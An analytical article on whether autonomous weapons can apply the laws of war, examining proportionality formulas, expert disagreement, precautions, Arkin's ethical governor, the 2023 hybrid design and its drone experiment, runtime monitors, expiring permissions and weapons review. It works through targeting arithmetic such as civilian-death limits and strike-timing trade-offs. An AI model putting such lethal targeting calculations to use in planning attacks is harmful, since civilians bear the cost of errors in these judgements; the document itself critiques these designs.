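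A cut-off for civilian deaths is easy to program, but it determines who may approve an attack, not whether the attack is lawful. Killing 19 civilians to hit one sentry would be within a limit of 20 and almost certainly unlawful. A strike that exceeded the limit might be lawful if it stopped a major offensive. Similarly, the Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* explains that no overall ratio of civilian to combatant deaths makes a campaign proportionate or disproportionate, because heavy losses can be lawful if the military gain is critical and small losses can be unlawful.

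Armies can make cut-offs more precise by setting a different one for each type of target, for example 5 for a launcher and 20 for a regional headquarters. In the formula, this means multiplying p by a standard advantage for each type. Armies then don't have to score every target separately, but a launcher that threatens tomorrow's offensive gets the same limit as one that has run out of rockets.

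### How far experts disagree

If experts agreed on how much harm was excessive, engineers could use their answers to set p. In the largest test of this, *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) examined how reliably people apply the proportionality rule. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. They read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*.

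De Wijze and colleagues looked for three signs of reliability: agreement between experts, sensitivity to the factors that should matter, and resistance to bias. Unlike the members of the public, the academics and officers responded well to the relevant factors and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group of experts agreed reasonably well on how to apply it. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said they had hoped experts would supply the coefficient that turns military value into a permitted number of casualties, but "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

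The officers came from only two countries, and two written scenarios can't cover the range of real attacks. Commanders can also usually consult legal advisers and colleagues, which might bring their answers closer together. People who disagree about a limit can still agree about many strikes. Suppose three officers would accept at most 2, 8 and 30 civilian deaths, respectively, in a strike on the launcher. All three would approve a strike expected to kill one civilian and reject one expected to kill 40, but they would disagree about one expected to kill five.

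Part of the disagreement may come from politics. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment on the targeted killing of suspected terrorists, the judgements of 331 lawyers and legal academics depended on both the facts of the case and the participants' ideology. Interviewing more experts would not remove this influence if most of them had similar views.

The source of the information also matters. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI system for targeting decisions. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the 2,015 participants tended to distrust the machine, although many people had feared they would defer to it. The distrust was greater when expected civilian harm was high, and explanations of the machine's output reduced it. Researchers writing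 for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) report the same pattern. Their participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, but the difference disappeared when they received more detail. The researchers warn against relying too much on a single study. An experiment also can't reproduce the routine of a long campaign, in which an officer may already have seen hundreds of the machine's recommendations.

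### What disagreement means for a machine

A designer who chooses p is choosing one expert's position over another's. Averaging the three officers' limits doesn't avoid this, because the mean is about 13 deaths, which none of them chose and two would consider excessive. The median is 8, and one officer would still object to a strike at that limit.

A model trained on expert labels has the same problem in a less visible form. A model trained on American officers' labels will probably permit more harm than one trained on Israeli officers' labels, although both could score well when tested against their own group. The results on trust suggest that the labels might also change with how the organisers present the information. High accuracy is therefore hard to interpret. If two randomly chosen experts agree on 70% of cases, a model that matches one of them 95% of the time has learned that expert's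 opinions.

Developers can preserve the experts' disagreement instead of averaging their answers. A model could predict what share of experts would approve a strike, and a rule could then permit only strikes that nearly all of them would approve. With the three officers, the limit for the launcher would be two deaths. A human commander would have to decide on any strike with between two and 30 deaths, including the one with five.

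Zurek and his co-authors argue that the law requires a reasonable judgement, not the one right answer. A commander must be able to state the expected advantage and harm and explain why the attack seemed proportionate, and the attack is lawful as long as that judgement isn't unreasonable. Commanders can't explain exactly how much weight they gave to each additional waiter who might be hurt in a hotel, and nobody expects them to. On this view, a machine complies with the law if its verdicts stay within the range of reasonable ones, and the experts' disagreement shows only that the range is wide.

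This is a good answer to anyone who demands a single correct p. But somebody has to find the edges of the range, and the experiments give no reason to think that every expert's answer was reasonable. The range also has a different effect when one program makes every decision. Suppose commanders' reasonable limits for a launcher are spread evenly between 2 and 30 deaths. About a quarter of the commanders would approve a strike expected to kill 23 people. A program with its limit set at 30 would approve every such strike. Many more civilians would die, even though a reasonable commander could have made any one of these decisions.

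There is also a dispute about whether a fixed coefficient is a judgement. A commander who sets p and the advantage scores for one operation, knowing the plans and the area, has arguably made the judgement in advance, but it remains valid only while the facts behind it stay the same. If the attacker empties the supply depot at noon, destroying the launcher becomes much less valuable. The drone above the launcher can't detect this because the launcher itself hasn't changed, so someone would have to send the weapon a new score.

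Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, concludes from the disagreement that armies should focus on the steps they take before deciding to attack and on investigating the harm afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical sequel to the 2020 study, expresses doubt that experts can offer practical guidance on proportionality and turns to virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. Neither approach produces a value for p. Cohen's approach is easier to build into a machine, because a program can check whether somebody estimated the harm, how old the information was and who approved the result.

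## Precautions: comparing options and calling off an attack

Distinction and proportionality are tests of a proposed attack. The rule on precautions also requires the attacker to look for a less harmful attack, and to keep checking the chosen one while it can still be stopped. Striking the rocket launcher may be proportionate even if it would kill five civilians, but it is still unlawful if the attacker could easily have waited until the residents had left for work.

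In computing terms, this is a search problem. The attacker has to generate options, gather information, compare the options, choose one, and call off the attack if the facts change. An attacker with three possible targets, four weapons, eight directions of approach and 24 starting hours has 3 × 4 × 8 × 24 = 2,304 options. A staff officer might have time to compare five of them, while a program could compare them all in seconds if it had a harm estimate for each.

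A search this wide tends to select options whose harm has been underestimated, though. Suppose every option would kill five civilians, and the estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of one death. The lowest of the 2,304 estimates will then be about 1.5 deaths, and the program will report that option as unusually safe even though it would kill as many civilians as any other. Planners can reduce this problem by estimating the harm of the chosen option again with a different method.

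The program also can't choose an option that isn't on its list, which Zurek and colleagues assume another component generates. If that component leaves out waiting until morning, the program can't choose to wait, whatever formula it uses to compare options.

### What the duties require of a program

Article 57 begins with the duty of constant care to spare civilians, which *Precautions in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) also lists as a rule of customary law. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) points out that this duty covers all military operations, including troop movements before any fighting. It therefore applies to a drone's route as well as its target. *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare* (International Law Association study group, 2017) adds that the duty is continuous and demands more care as the risk to civilians rises. A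 program can't satisfy it with a single check before take-off.

An attacker can meet the duty to verify a target and still be wrong about it. Quéguiner explains that attackers must use the most effective means reasonably available, get more information if they are in doubt, and update it if time passes before the attack. A planning program therefore has to record how and when each fact was established, and a monitoring program needs an expiry time for each fact. A report of soldiers in a house might expire after an hour. The program must also keep the evidence separate from the conclusion. In 2003 American forces tracked Iraqi leaders through their satellite phones, but a phone's location doesn't prove that its owner is there.

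A planner choosing the means and methods of attack has to compare times and directions as well as weapons. During the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to line up their attacks on city bridges so that bombs that missed would fall in the river. In 2003 American forces tried to bomb Iraqi cities at night, when the streets were empty. Night would be the wrong time to hit a block of flats, so the program needs an estimate for each building at each hour. It should also compare weapons by expected harm instead of accuracy, because a guided 1,000-pound bomb may do more damage than an unguided 250-pound one. The study group found no general duty to use the most precise weapon available, but an attacker must use a guided weapon if doing so is feasible and would reduce civilian harm.

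Under the duty to refrain from excessive attacks, each option must pass the proportionality test. Warnings need a separate calculation, because civilians must have time to leave but not so much time that they stop taking the threat seriously. Quéguiner mentions leaflets dropped in Lebanon in 2006 only two hours before a threatened attack. In 1999 NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities about the television studio in Belgrade on 12 April but bombed it on 23 April, when the threat no longer seemed real. A program could estimate how long an evacuation takes and set the time of the attack accordingly. It must not then treat the area as empty, because civilians who stay behind keep their protection, and some may be too ill to move.

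### What "feasible" depends on

Several of these duties require only what is feasible. A post published by the ICRC (2021) describes Article 57 as a negotiated balance between military and humanitarian considerations, most visible in the word "feasible". When Britain signed the Protocol, its definition of the word mentioned the success of military operations but not humanitarian considerations. Britain added these when it ratified the Protocol. *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare* reports that states now widely accept a definition that includes both.

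A precaution can be technically possible for one weapon but not feasible for the army. According to the study group, a commander may save a scarce munition for a later attack, or keep a surveillance aircraft for another target. Suppose an army has one small guided bomb left. Using it on the launcher tonight would reduce the expected deaths from five to two. Using it tomorrow on a target beside a school would reduce them from 15 to three. The expected deaths from both attacks total eight if the army saves the bomb and 17 if it uses the bomb tonight. A program that minimises the harm of each attack separately would use it tonight.

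A drone's computer has data on the drone's fuel and weapons, but it may have none on tomorrow's targets or on whether another drone is free to look at the flats from the other side. Somebody has to supply this information and keep it up to date. The program's makers also have to decide which factors count. The 2015 American manual lists money among the relevant circumstances, but the study group rejects this because commanders could easily use remote financial considerations to avoid taking precautions. Risk to the attacker's troops counts, but it doesn't automatically outweigh the risk to civilians.

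Lack of resources is only a limited excuse. The study group concludes that an army must not attack if it lacks the means to establish that a target is a military objective. A program should therefore never treat the lack of a better sensor as a reason to skip verification.

### The lowest ratio of harm to advantage

Kwik and colleagues express the duty to minimise harm as a formula. Their rule selects the option with the lowest value of:

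incidental harm ÷ military advantage

Suppose one option has an advantage of 100 and a harm of 10, and another has an advantage of 50 and a harm of 6. The ratios of harm to advantage are 0.10 and 0.12, so the rule selects the first option, which kills four more people. The reason Kwik and colleagues give is that if a precaution would sacrifice too much military advantage, a commander may choose an option that better balances advantage and harm.

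That is a fair reading of "feasible", but the treaty requires attackers to minimise incidental harm, not to get the most advantage for each death. Suppose both options silence the launcher, which is all the commander needs, and the first also destroys a store of spare parts. The treaty's wording then favours the second option, with six deaths. If the commander also needs the spare parts destroyed, the second option isn't a real alternative, even though the ratio of advantage to deaths is the same.

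The formula also gives each life less weight as the number of people at risk grows. Starting from an advantage of 100 units, it justifies giving up almost 50 to reduce the deaths from two to one, just under 10 to reduce them from ten to nine, and just under one to reduce them from 100 to 99. Nothing in the treaty suggests that saving one person should matter less because 99 others will die.

An option that harms nobody has a ratio of zero, so it beats every harmful option even if it achieves almost nothing. In this design, an attack must pass every test, including one for the commander's goals. A harmless but useless option can therefore win the minimisation test and fail the test for goals. No attack is then permitted, which protects civilians as an unintended side effect.

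A rule closer to the treaty would first remove the options that aren't feasible or don't achieve the goal, then choose the least harmful of the rest. If the minimum advantage is 50, it selects the attack with six deaths. If the minimum is 80, it selects the one with ten. The commander would have to set the minimum before seeing the harm estimates, or he or she could easily choose one that excludes an inconvenient option.

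The 2023 version by Zurek and colleagues selects the option with the highest product of military advantage and civilian well-being. If the outcomes are certain and well-being is 1 divided by harm, the two options score 10 and about 8.3, so the choice is the same.

### When are two targets similar?

Article 57(3) requires an attacker to choose the target that endangers civilians least, but only among targets that offer a "similar" military advantage. Quéguiner gives the example of cutting an enemy's telephone lines in the countryside instead of bombing an exchange in a town.

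The 2015 American manual denied that this rule was part of customary law. Just Security's *The Defense Department Stands Alone on Target Selection* criticises that position with an example. An enemy's supplies travel along a road through a city and then a road through empty countryside. Destroying either road would stop them, but an attack on the city road would kill at least ten civilians. The manual would allow the attacker to choose the city road. Yet it required attackers to choose a less harmful weapon if it offered the same advantage, and it is hard to see why the choice of target should be different.

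Kwik and colleagues' formula for this rule selects target x if the advantages are similar and x is less harmful, and otherwise selects target y. They don't define "similar". If the advantages are far apart, the formula always selects y, so the result depends on which target the programmer called y. The treaty rule doesn't apply in that case, and the formula shouldn't select either target.

Zurek and colleagues treat two military advantages as "similar" only if they are exactly equal, and estimates with several decimal places almost never are. If attacking one road has an estimated advantage of 10.01 and would kill ten civilians, and attacking another has an advantage of 10.00 and would kill one, both attacks pass the test. A program that then ranked them by advantage would put the deadlier attack first.

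In the full model, the minimisation test would reject that attack. Any option that passes the minimisation test also passes the target-choice test, because an equally valuable and less harmful target would have a higher product. The target-choice test therefore never changes the full model's result, but it matters if an army uses it separately, which the model allows.

The obvious repair is to count two advantages as similar if they differ by no more than a set tolerance, and to reject any target that has a similar but less harmful alternative. Here is the result with a tolerance of 0.5:

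| Target | Advantage | Expected deaths | Less harmful target within 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | 6 | Depot | Rejected |
| Depot | 9.5 | 5 | Radio mast | Rejected |
| Radio mast | 9 | 4 | None | Kept |

Only the radio mast is left, although its military advantage is not similar to the bridge's. In the same way, a chain of 19 targets, each worth 0.5 less than the one before, could force an attacker to give up a target worth 10 for one worth 1.

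A programmer can stop the drift by comparing every target with the one the commander would otherwise attack. If that target is the bridge, only the depot is similar, so the program selects it. But a commander who had started with the depot would have to attack the radio mast. The problem comes from the word "similar", because small differences add up to a large one, and any fixed tolerance will have an arbitrary cutoff.

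### The value of waiting

An attacker can also delay a strike to gather more information. Suppose the flats beside the launcher are equally likely to hold ten people or to be empty. A strike now would kill everyone inside, so the expected harm is five deaths. With an advantage of 20 and a proportionality limit of 0.4, the strike is lawful on the present information, because the ratio of harm to advantage is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. If the attacker knew that the ten people were there, the ratio would be 0.5 and the strike would be unlawful.

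A drone could show within 20 minutes whether the flats are empty, but there is a 10% chance that the launcher will leave in the meantime. If the attacker waits and strikes only if the flats are empty, the expected advantage is 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 9, and the expected number of deaths is zero.

Waiting therefore reduces expected deaths by five and advantage by 11 units. But ten of those units come from striking occupied flats, which the attacker could not lawfully do if it had full information. Only the remaining unit is lost because the launcher may escape.

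To make this choice automatically, a program needs an exchange rate between deaths and advantage. The proportionality limit implies 2.5 units for each death (1 ÷ 0.4). Striking now scores 20 − (5 × 2.5) = 7.5, and waiting scores 9. Waiting scores higher as long as the chance that the launcher leaves is below 25%. If the launcher keeps firing during the 20 minutes, the program must subtract the expected damage from the score for waiting. It must also allow for the drone's mistakes. If the drone reports occupied flats as empty 10% of the time, but never reports empty flats as occupied, the score for waiting falls to about 8.8.

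The exchange rate is the weak point, because the duty to minimise harm applies even when the expected harm is well below the proportionality limit. At four units for each death, striking now scores zero, so waiting is better if there is any chance that the launcher will stay.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the certainty required for an attack as a fixed threshold. In this example, a strike despite 50% doubt can be justified if the launcher is about to leave, but not if it will be there all day.

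Attackers have the least time for precautions when a target appears unexpectedly. Quéguiner cites an assessment of the 2003 war in Iraq which found that American estimates of civilian harm usually worked rather well for planned targets, but that attacks on emerging targets were often disproportionate because there was no time for a precise estimate. Software that produced a good estimate in seconds would be most useful for emerging targets.

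### Monitoring an attack under way

Even after choosing among the options, the attacker must cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that autonomous weapons must be able to do this in response to outside information or to evidence from their own sensors. Jensen sees nothing in how they are built that would prevent this.

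One way to make a system call off an attack is runtime monitoring, in which a small, separate program monitors the main system as it runs and blocks any action that would break a written condition. For example, it might block the release of a bomb unless the system last observed the target less than 30 seconds ago, the sensors detect nobody else within 50 metres, and the commander's permission is still valid. Engineers can often prove that such a small program works as specified, which they can't do for a large image classifier.

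Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only prohibitions. It can block an attack until the log contains a warning, but it can't ensure that anyone sends the warning. It will also allow an attack if the classifier misses a red cross on a roof.

People sometimes notice problems that no written condition covers. On 14 April 1999, after NATO aircraft had attacked vehicles in a convoy in Yugoslavia, planners began to doubt that the convoy was military, because Yugoslav forces didn't usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. It reported civilian as well as military vehicles, and NATO cancelled the attacks. A monitor would have stopped the attacks only if its conditions had included convoy size or if it had a more general way to detect unusual situations.

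Kwik and colleagues call the last moment at which an attack can be stopped the execution moment, such as pulling a trigger or launching a weapon that nobody can recall. For an artillery shell, it comes when the gun fires, but it can come later for a guided weapon. In another case from 1999, a NATO pilot released a weapon, then noticed a church near the target and steered the weapon into woods.

Suppose a missile needs one second to recognise a person, 0.1 seconds to check its conditions and four seconds to turn away. If anything appears less than 5.1 seconds before impact, the missile cannot turn away in time. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about 8 metres in that time, and a car at 15 metres per second covers about 77. A designer could therefore require an empty zone that extends 77 metres beyond the reach of the blast, though a town may have no such zone. With the zone empty,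 no car could enter the blast area after the missile's last chance to turn away, provided that its sensors detect everything in the zone and nothing moves faster than 15 metres per second.

Whoever carries out an attack may also know too little to judge its military advantage. Quéguiner describes a plan to stop an army by destroying every bridge across a river. A pilot who considers only one bridge may think the civilian harm excessive, although the operation as a whole is proportionate. A pilot who sees refugees under the bridge must still suspend the attack. A monitor on a missile could do the same, but if the target had lost its military value, someone else would have to send it that information, as with the emptied supply depot.

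### When communications fail

Over an unreliable radio link, a commander can't be sure that an order to cancel an attack has reached the weapon. The weapon can send a confirmation, but that may be lost too, and no number of repeated messages gives certainty. If a weapon attacks unless it receives an order to stop, there is therefore no guarantee that the commander can stop it.

A safer design uses permission that expires. Suppose the commander's station sends a new permission every 20 seconds, each valid for 60 seconds. To cancel the attack, the commander stops sending them. Even if the link has failed, the weapon can't begin its final approach more than 60 seconds after the last permission was sent, as long as its clock is accurate. If it keeps checking the permission during the approach and can turn away until five seconds before impact, any impact will come no more than 65 seconds after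 the last permission was sent.

Calling off an attack must be safe too. Jensen quotes the lawyers Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, who argue that an unmanned aircraft shouldn't crash into civilian objects when it loses contact with its operator. A missile diverted from its target also has to land somewhere, so the planner needs to choose an empty place before launch and check that the missile can still reach it.

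If a weapon's permission to attack expires after a period without contact, an enemy can stop the weapon by jamming its radio. Resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons. An army could allow a longer period where the facts are unlikely to change, perhaps 20 minutes for attacks on radars in an empty desert, and only a few seconds in a town. The commander has to set the period before the link fails, because nobody can shorten it afterwards.

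## Complete designs for law-compliant targeting systems

A weapon that applied the law on its own would have to combine all of these tests with components that supply the facts, propose attacks and block any that fail the tests. Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed such a system between 2007 and 2012, with funding from the US Army. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers published another design in 2023. Both groups tested their ideas only in simulation.

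### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin started from a common kind of robot controller, in which a planning layer directs the mission and a faster layer responds to sensor data. An abstract reproduced in FoAM's *robot ethics* lists four additions to this design. The best known, the ethical governor, checks each lethal action that the controller proposes and suppresses any that breaks a rule. The other three build constraints into the robot's behaviour from the start, restrict the robot after it has caused wrongful harm, and advise operators about their responsibility for deploying it.

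The governor stores each rule as a constraint. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) requires every constraint to contain a logical formula, for example in deontic logic. Other fields describe the rule in ordinary English, show whether it is active on the current mission, and record whether it forbids or requires the use of force. The prohibitions come mainly from the laws of war, and the obligations from the rules of engagement, which are military orders on when to use force.

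Before the robot fires, the governor turns sensor and mission data into logical statements and compares them with the active constraints. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. If the governor blocks an action, it warns the operator about the constraint at risk and notifies the planning layer, which can look for another way to carry out the mission.

An attack that passes these checks goes to a component that estimates harm. For each combination of weapon, aiming pattern and release position it considers, the component predicts the chance of destroying the target and the damage to civilians and their property. It looks for a combination that will probably destroy the target while keeping that damage within a limit. The limit rises with the target's military necessity, which people enter with the mission data, so the governor does not have to assess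 it.

The operator can reverse the governor's decision in either direction:

| Governor's decision | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids | Off | Robot holds fire |
| Forbids | On | Robot fires on human authority |
| Permits | Off | Robot fires |
| Permits | On | Robot holds fire |

A single switch that reversed the governor's decision would be dangerous. Suppose the governor has permitted an attack, and the operator sees a child and switches the override on to stop it. If the governor detects the child at the same moment and withdraws its permission, the override now orders the robot to fire. Arkin recommended requiring two people with separate keys to authorise any attack that the governor forbids, which would prevent this accident. The governor still can't guarantee that attacks are lawful, because two people who agree to break the law can override it. *Responsibility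 and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that advises operators about their responsibility before a mission begins.

### What the governor's simulations showed

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor on a simulated armed drone. One scenario was based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when American forces held fire on about 190 suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral. In the simulation, the drone detected enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because a constraint prohibited attacks there. In another scenario, the target was lawful but close to civilian buildings, and the program searched for a weapon and release position that would spare the buildings.

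The simulator gave the governor the cemetery's location and the fighters' identities, so the demonstration showed that the program applies a constraint when given the relevant facts. It didn't measure how often a real drone would get those facts right. Arkin and colleagues present the work as a prototype and a demonstration.

A later simulation tested the component that restricts the robot after wrongful harm. After each strike, the program compared the actual harm with the forecast and added any excess to a variable called "guilt". When guilt passed a threshold, the drone lost the use of its most destructive weapons. Guilt could not fall during the mission. This mechanism takes effect only after someone has died, and it depends on an accurate count of the dead.

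Arkin's 2007 report, quoted in Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, describes its first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

### A decision's path through the 2023 design

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) gives a later account of Arkin's system. Zurek and colleagues object that the system is purely knowledge-based, focuses more on moral than legal questions, and offers no way to connect its rules to learned models. Their own design is a hybrid system based on the targeting cycle, the steps that NATO officers follow from setting goals to assessing the results of an attack.

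The strike on the rocket launcher beside the flats would pass through the system like this:

1. One module uses intelligence reports to generate options, such as hitting the launcher now with a large bomb, hitting it now with a small one, or hitting a different launcher.
2. The distinction module removes options aimed at civilians, civilian objects or soldiers who are out of the fight.
3. A prediction module estimates the probability of each result, for example that the small bomb destroys the launcher and kills two residents.
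4. An evaluation module scores each result for military advantage and for the well-being of civilians, and another module averages the scores according to the probabilities.
5. Separate modules apply the proportionality, minimisation and target-choice tests, check weapons treaties, and compare the expected result with the commander's goals.
6. The last module ranks the options that pass every test by military advantage. If none passes, there is no attack.

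The system can repeat these steps whenever new information arrives. The modules are separable, so a commander could delegate only one task, such as minimising harm, and make every other judgement personally.

Zurek and colleagues call steps 1 to 4 the cognitive part, and allow it to use learned models that nobody can fully explain. The tests in step 5 must be explicit, because an army has to be able to justify an attack afterwards. Distinction is also a legal test, but the design puts it in step 2, among the components that depend on recognising objects and situations. An investigator could therefore read why the system considered a strike proportionate but have no explanation of why it considered the target a fighter.

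The distinction module also receives too little information. Its specified inputs are the options and their parameters, such as the type of weapon, but not the sensor data. If a soldier in the target area raises his hands, somebody has to make sure the description of the option includes this.

The design takes a good deal for granted:

- Some mechanism can generate the available options.
- The distinction module works. Zurek and colleagues admit that this would require sophisticated recognition, and expect it sooner for telling military from civilian aircraft than for direct participation in hostilities.
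- The system can predict the results of an attack and their probabilities.
- Someone has encoded the weapons treaties that bind the state.
- The commander knows how reliable the system is and how it will probably behave, and remains legally responsible for the attack.

Kwik and colleagues call their 2022 version "deliberately built optimistically" because it puts every legal test into one machine to show how the tests fit together.

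Zurek and colleagues consider the scoring in step 4 the main difficulty and suggest, as another option, that a commander could supply the scores. They leave open whether people still control the weapon if a program does the scoring and their only influence is through the program's formula or training data.

### Twenty-four options in four districts

Zurek and colleagues presented an experiment with these tests at JURIX 2022, a conference on legal knowledge systems. Mostafa Mohajeri Parizi, who wrote most of the code, describes a refined and extended version in a doctoral thesis, *An Agent-based Approach to the Governance of Complex Cyber-Infrastructures* (2024).

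In the scenario, an army is trying to capture a city whose defenders track troop movements with the city's smart sensors. Drones must disable the data network in each district by destroying a data centre or one of two relay stations with either a heavy or a light missile, which gives six options per district. The heavy missile is needed for targets inside buildings, but it does more damage. The drones never misidentify anyone, and their missiles never miss.

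Each drone consists of two programs. One wants to attack and chooses among the options, while the other, a "normative advisor", applies the legal tests and reports which options pass. Programmers can therefore change the rules without touching the part that flies the drone. Mohajeri Parizi first wrote the advisor in eFLINT, a language for legal norms, and then again in Prolog because the eFLINT version was slow. The results were as follows:

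| District | Situation | Lawful options | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Few civilians | 1 | Relay station in a field, 2 civilian deaths |
| B | Many civilians | 0 | None |
| C | Enemy president in the data centre, where a strike would kill 150 civilians | 1 | Relay station in a field, 2 civilian deaths |
| D | Few civilians | 2 | Relay station on a roof, 4 civilian deaths |

Mohajeri Parizi considers the results correct even for the controversial cases. Most of them look sensible, but the reversed inequality in the 2023 article is also in the code. An attack passes the proportionality test if its military advantage is no greater than its score for civilian well-being (the coefficient p is 1). In District A, a light missile fired at a data centre inside a building passes the test even though it would achieve almost nothing and kill four civilians.

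The proportionality test, one of the three legal tests, was backwards, but the minimisation test masked the error. The minimisation test multiplies advantage by well-being and rejects every option without the highest product, so it removed the useless attack in District A. The corrected proportionality test requires that product to reach a minimum, and any minimum above 0.20 and up to 0.40 gives the same final answers in all four districts. The twenty-four options were too few and too similar to expose the error.

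Setting p to 1 hid another error in the Prolog version as printed in the thesis. The code multiplies the well-being score by p but then compares the advantage with the original score. If an army changed p to make its drones more cautious, the Prolog version would behave as before.

In District D, two options tied on the minimisation test. One destroys a relay station in a field and kills one civilian. The other destroys a relay station on a roof, kills five enemy soldiers as a side effect, and kills four civilians. Their products are 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.6 × 0.75, both 0.45. The drone chose the option with the greater military advantage, which killed three more civilians, although either strike would have completed its mission. The first option would have been the only lawful choice if its well-being score had been 0.91 instead of 0.90, and unlawful if the score had been 0.89. The scores included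 a random adjustment and rounding, so a difference this small has no military or legal meaning.

After the experiment, Mohajeri Parizi also concluded that scoring the options is the difficult part, and left open whether anyone can build a program to do it.

### Enforcing a commander's limits

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a design from November 2026, avoids the scoring problem by leaving the hardest judgements to people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a general system for governing AI agents and includes a chapter on defence. A register links each autonomous system to a responsible legal person. A component called the legal interlock checks each proposed act against written clauses, then allows it, denies it or refers it to a named person.

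For a military system, the main source of these clauses is the mission plan. A planner writes it in the usual format for orders and pairs paragraphs with exact rules, each stating a condition, what it permits or forbids, and any notice required. The rules take effect when the officer approves the plan. A chip in the vehicle can enforce some of them without a radio link, and the system's authority ends when it reaches the plan's area or time limits. For some kinds of attack, the clauses can require several officers to approve, each through a separate interlock.

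Blycha and colleagues leave the judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer, though software may inform them. The interlock can therefore establish that an attack is within its orders, but not that it is lawful. It can reject altered intelligence data, but an unaltered photograph can still be mislabelled. If an officer approves an attack without thinking about it, the system records the approval and lets the attack proceed.

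Blycha and colleagues use an unarmed search and rescue drone in the mountains as their defence example and leave lethal weapons for a later paper. Supercomputer simulations are under way to compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without the architecture, but the results are not yet out.

### What a formal guarantee covers

Designers separate written rules from learned perception partly so they can prove things about the rules. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes one way to do this with model checking, in which software explores every state a program can reach. The method checks the actual decision-making code, while engineers separately analyse the continuous parts of the system, such as its movement. A model checker might prove that a drone never releases a bomb while its program contains the statement "hospital within blast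 range", but it can't prove that the program will contain that statement whenever a hospital is actually within range.

The guarantee is therefore conditional: the conclusion is correct if the predicates are correct. Suppose permission to attack depends on five predicates: the vehicle is a rocket launcher, it belongs to the enemy, its crew isn't surrendering, no hospital is within range, and the flats next door are empty. If each is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is:

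0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

The proof's condition fails in about 96 of every 1,000 decisions. Some of these errors only stop a lawful attack, but others could kill people unlawfully.

Even without the assumption of independence, all five predicates would be right between 90% of the time, if no two errors ever occurred together, and 98% of the time, if the errors always occurred together. To get all five right 99% of the time with independent errors, each would have to be right about 99.8% of the time. These rates apply only in the conditions under which they were measured.

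Whether a proof catches an error also depends on what the engineers choose to prove. Proving that the drones' code matched the published formulas would not have caught the reversed inequality, because the formulas themselves contained it. The engineers would have found it by trying to prove that a greater military advantage never makes a lawful attack unlawful.

A design should also never make an attack that damages the attacker's own position the only lawful option. The drone experiment could violate this principle because it multiplies scores that may range from −1 to 1, and two negative scores have a positive product. An attack that scored −0.9 for both military advantage and civilian well-being would have a product of 0.81, higher than any of the 24 real options. It would pass all three legal tests, and every sensible option would fail the minimisation test. The full 2023 design would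 normally prevent this by checking the commander's goals, but the experiment's three tests did not include that check.

### What a weapons review could test

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Kwik and colleagues explain that reviewers judge a weapon by its intended tasks and surroundings. Many states condemned Iraq for firing inaccurate Scud missiles at Israeli cities in 1991, but a Scud might pass a review if its makers intended it only for places without civilians. Similarly, a classifier that often mistakes civilian objects for military ones might be acceptable in a weapon that operates underwater.

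Reviewers of a hybrid system could read its written rules and compare them with the national manual. They could test the rules on cases with agreed answers, and on thousands of artificial cases to look for absurd results like those above. They could also test whether the weapon stays inside its permitted area and stops when its authority expires.

Testing perception takes far more work. To be 95% confident that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one civilian in 1,000, reviewers need about 3,000 independent trials with civilians and no false alarms. If the weapon is meant for ten distinct combinations of terrain, weather and clothing, the total rises to 30,000 trials. The trials must also resemble the war in which the army will use the weapon, and that war may not have started when the tests are run.

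No test can show that the proportionality coefficient is right, since experts don't agree on what it should be. But reviewers could check that a responsible official chose it, that the code uses it, and that military lawyers find the resulting verdicts reasonable. A review also can't replace judgement about a particular attack, because a weapon that is lawful in general can still hit the wrong house.

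A learned model may change after the review, through retraining or a software update. Blycha and colleagues propose tying the review to a registered version of the model, so that the system detects an unauthorised change and then loses some or all of its authority. Reviewers would know that the model had changed, but they would still have to find out whether the change mattered, perhaps by repeating most of the trials.

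American rules on autonomous weapons may also change soon. A Pentagon directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, but by November Blycha and colleagues had found no public evidence of one.

### Using force to the full legal extent

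A machine could pass every review and still kill people whom soldiers would have spared. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may follow the law better than people do, but they still object to them because the law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets and never requires them. Soldiers and commanders choose which lawful targets to attack, while machines would tend to attack them all.

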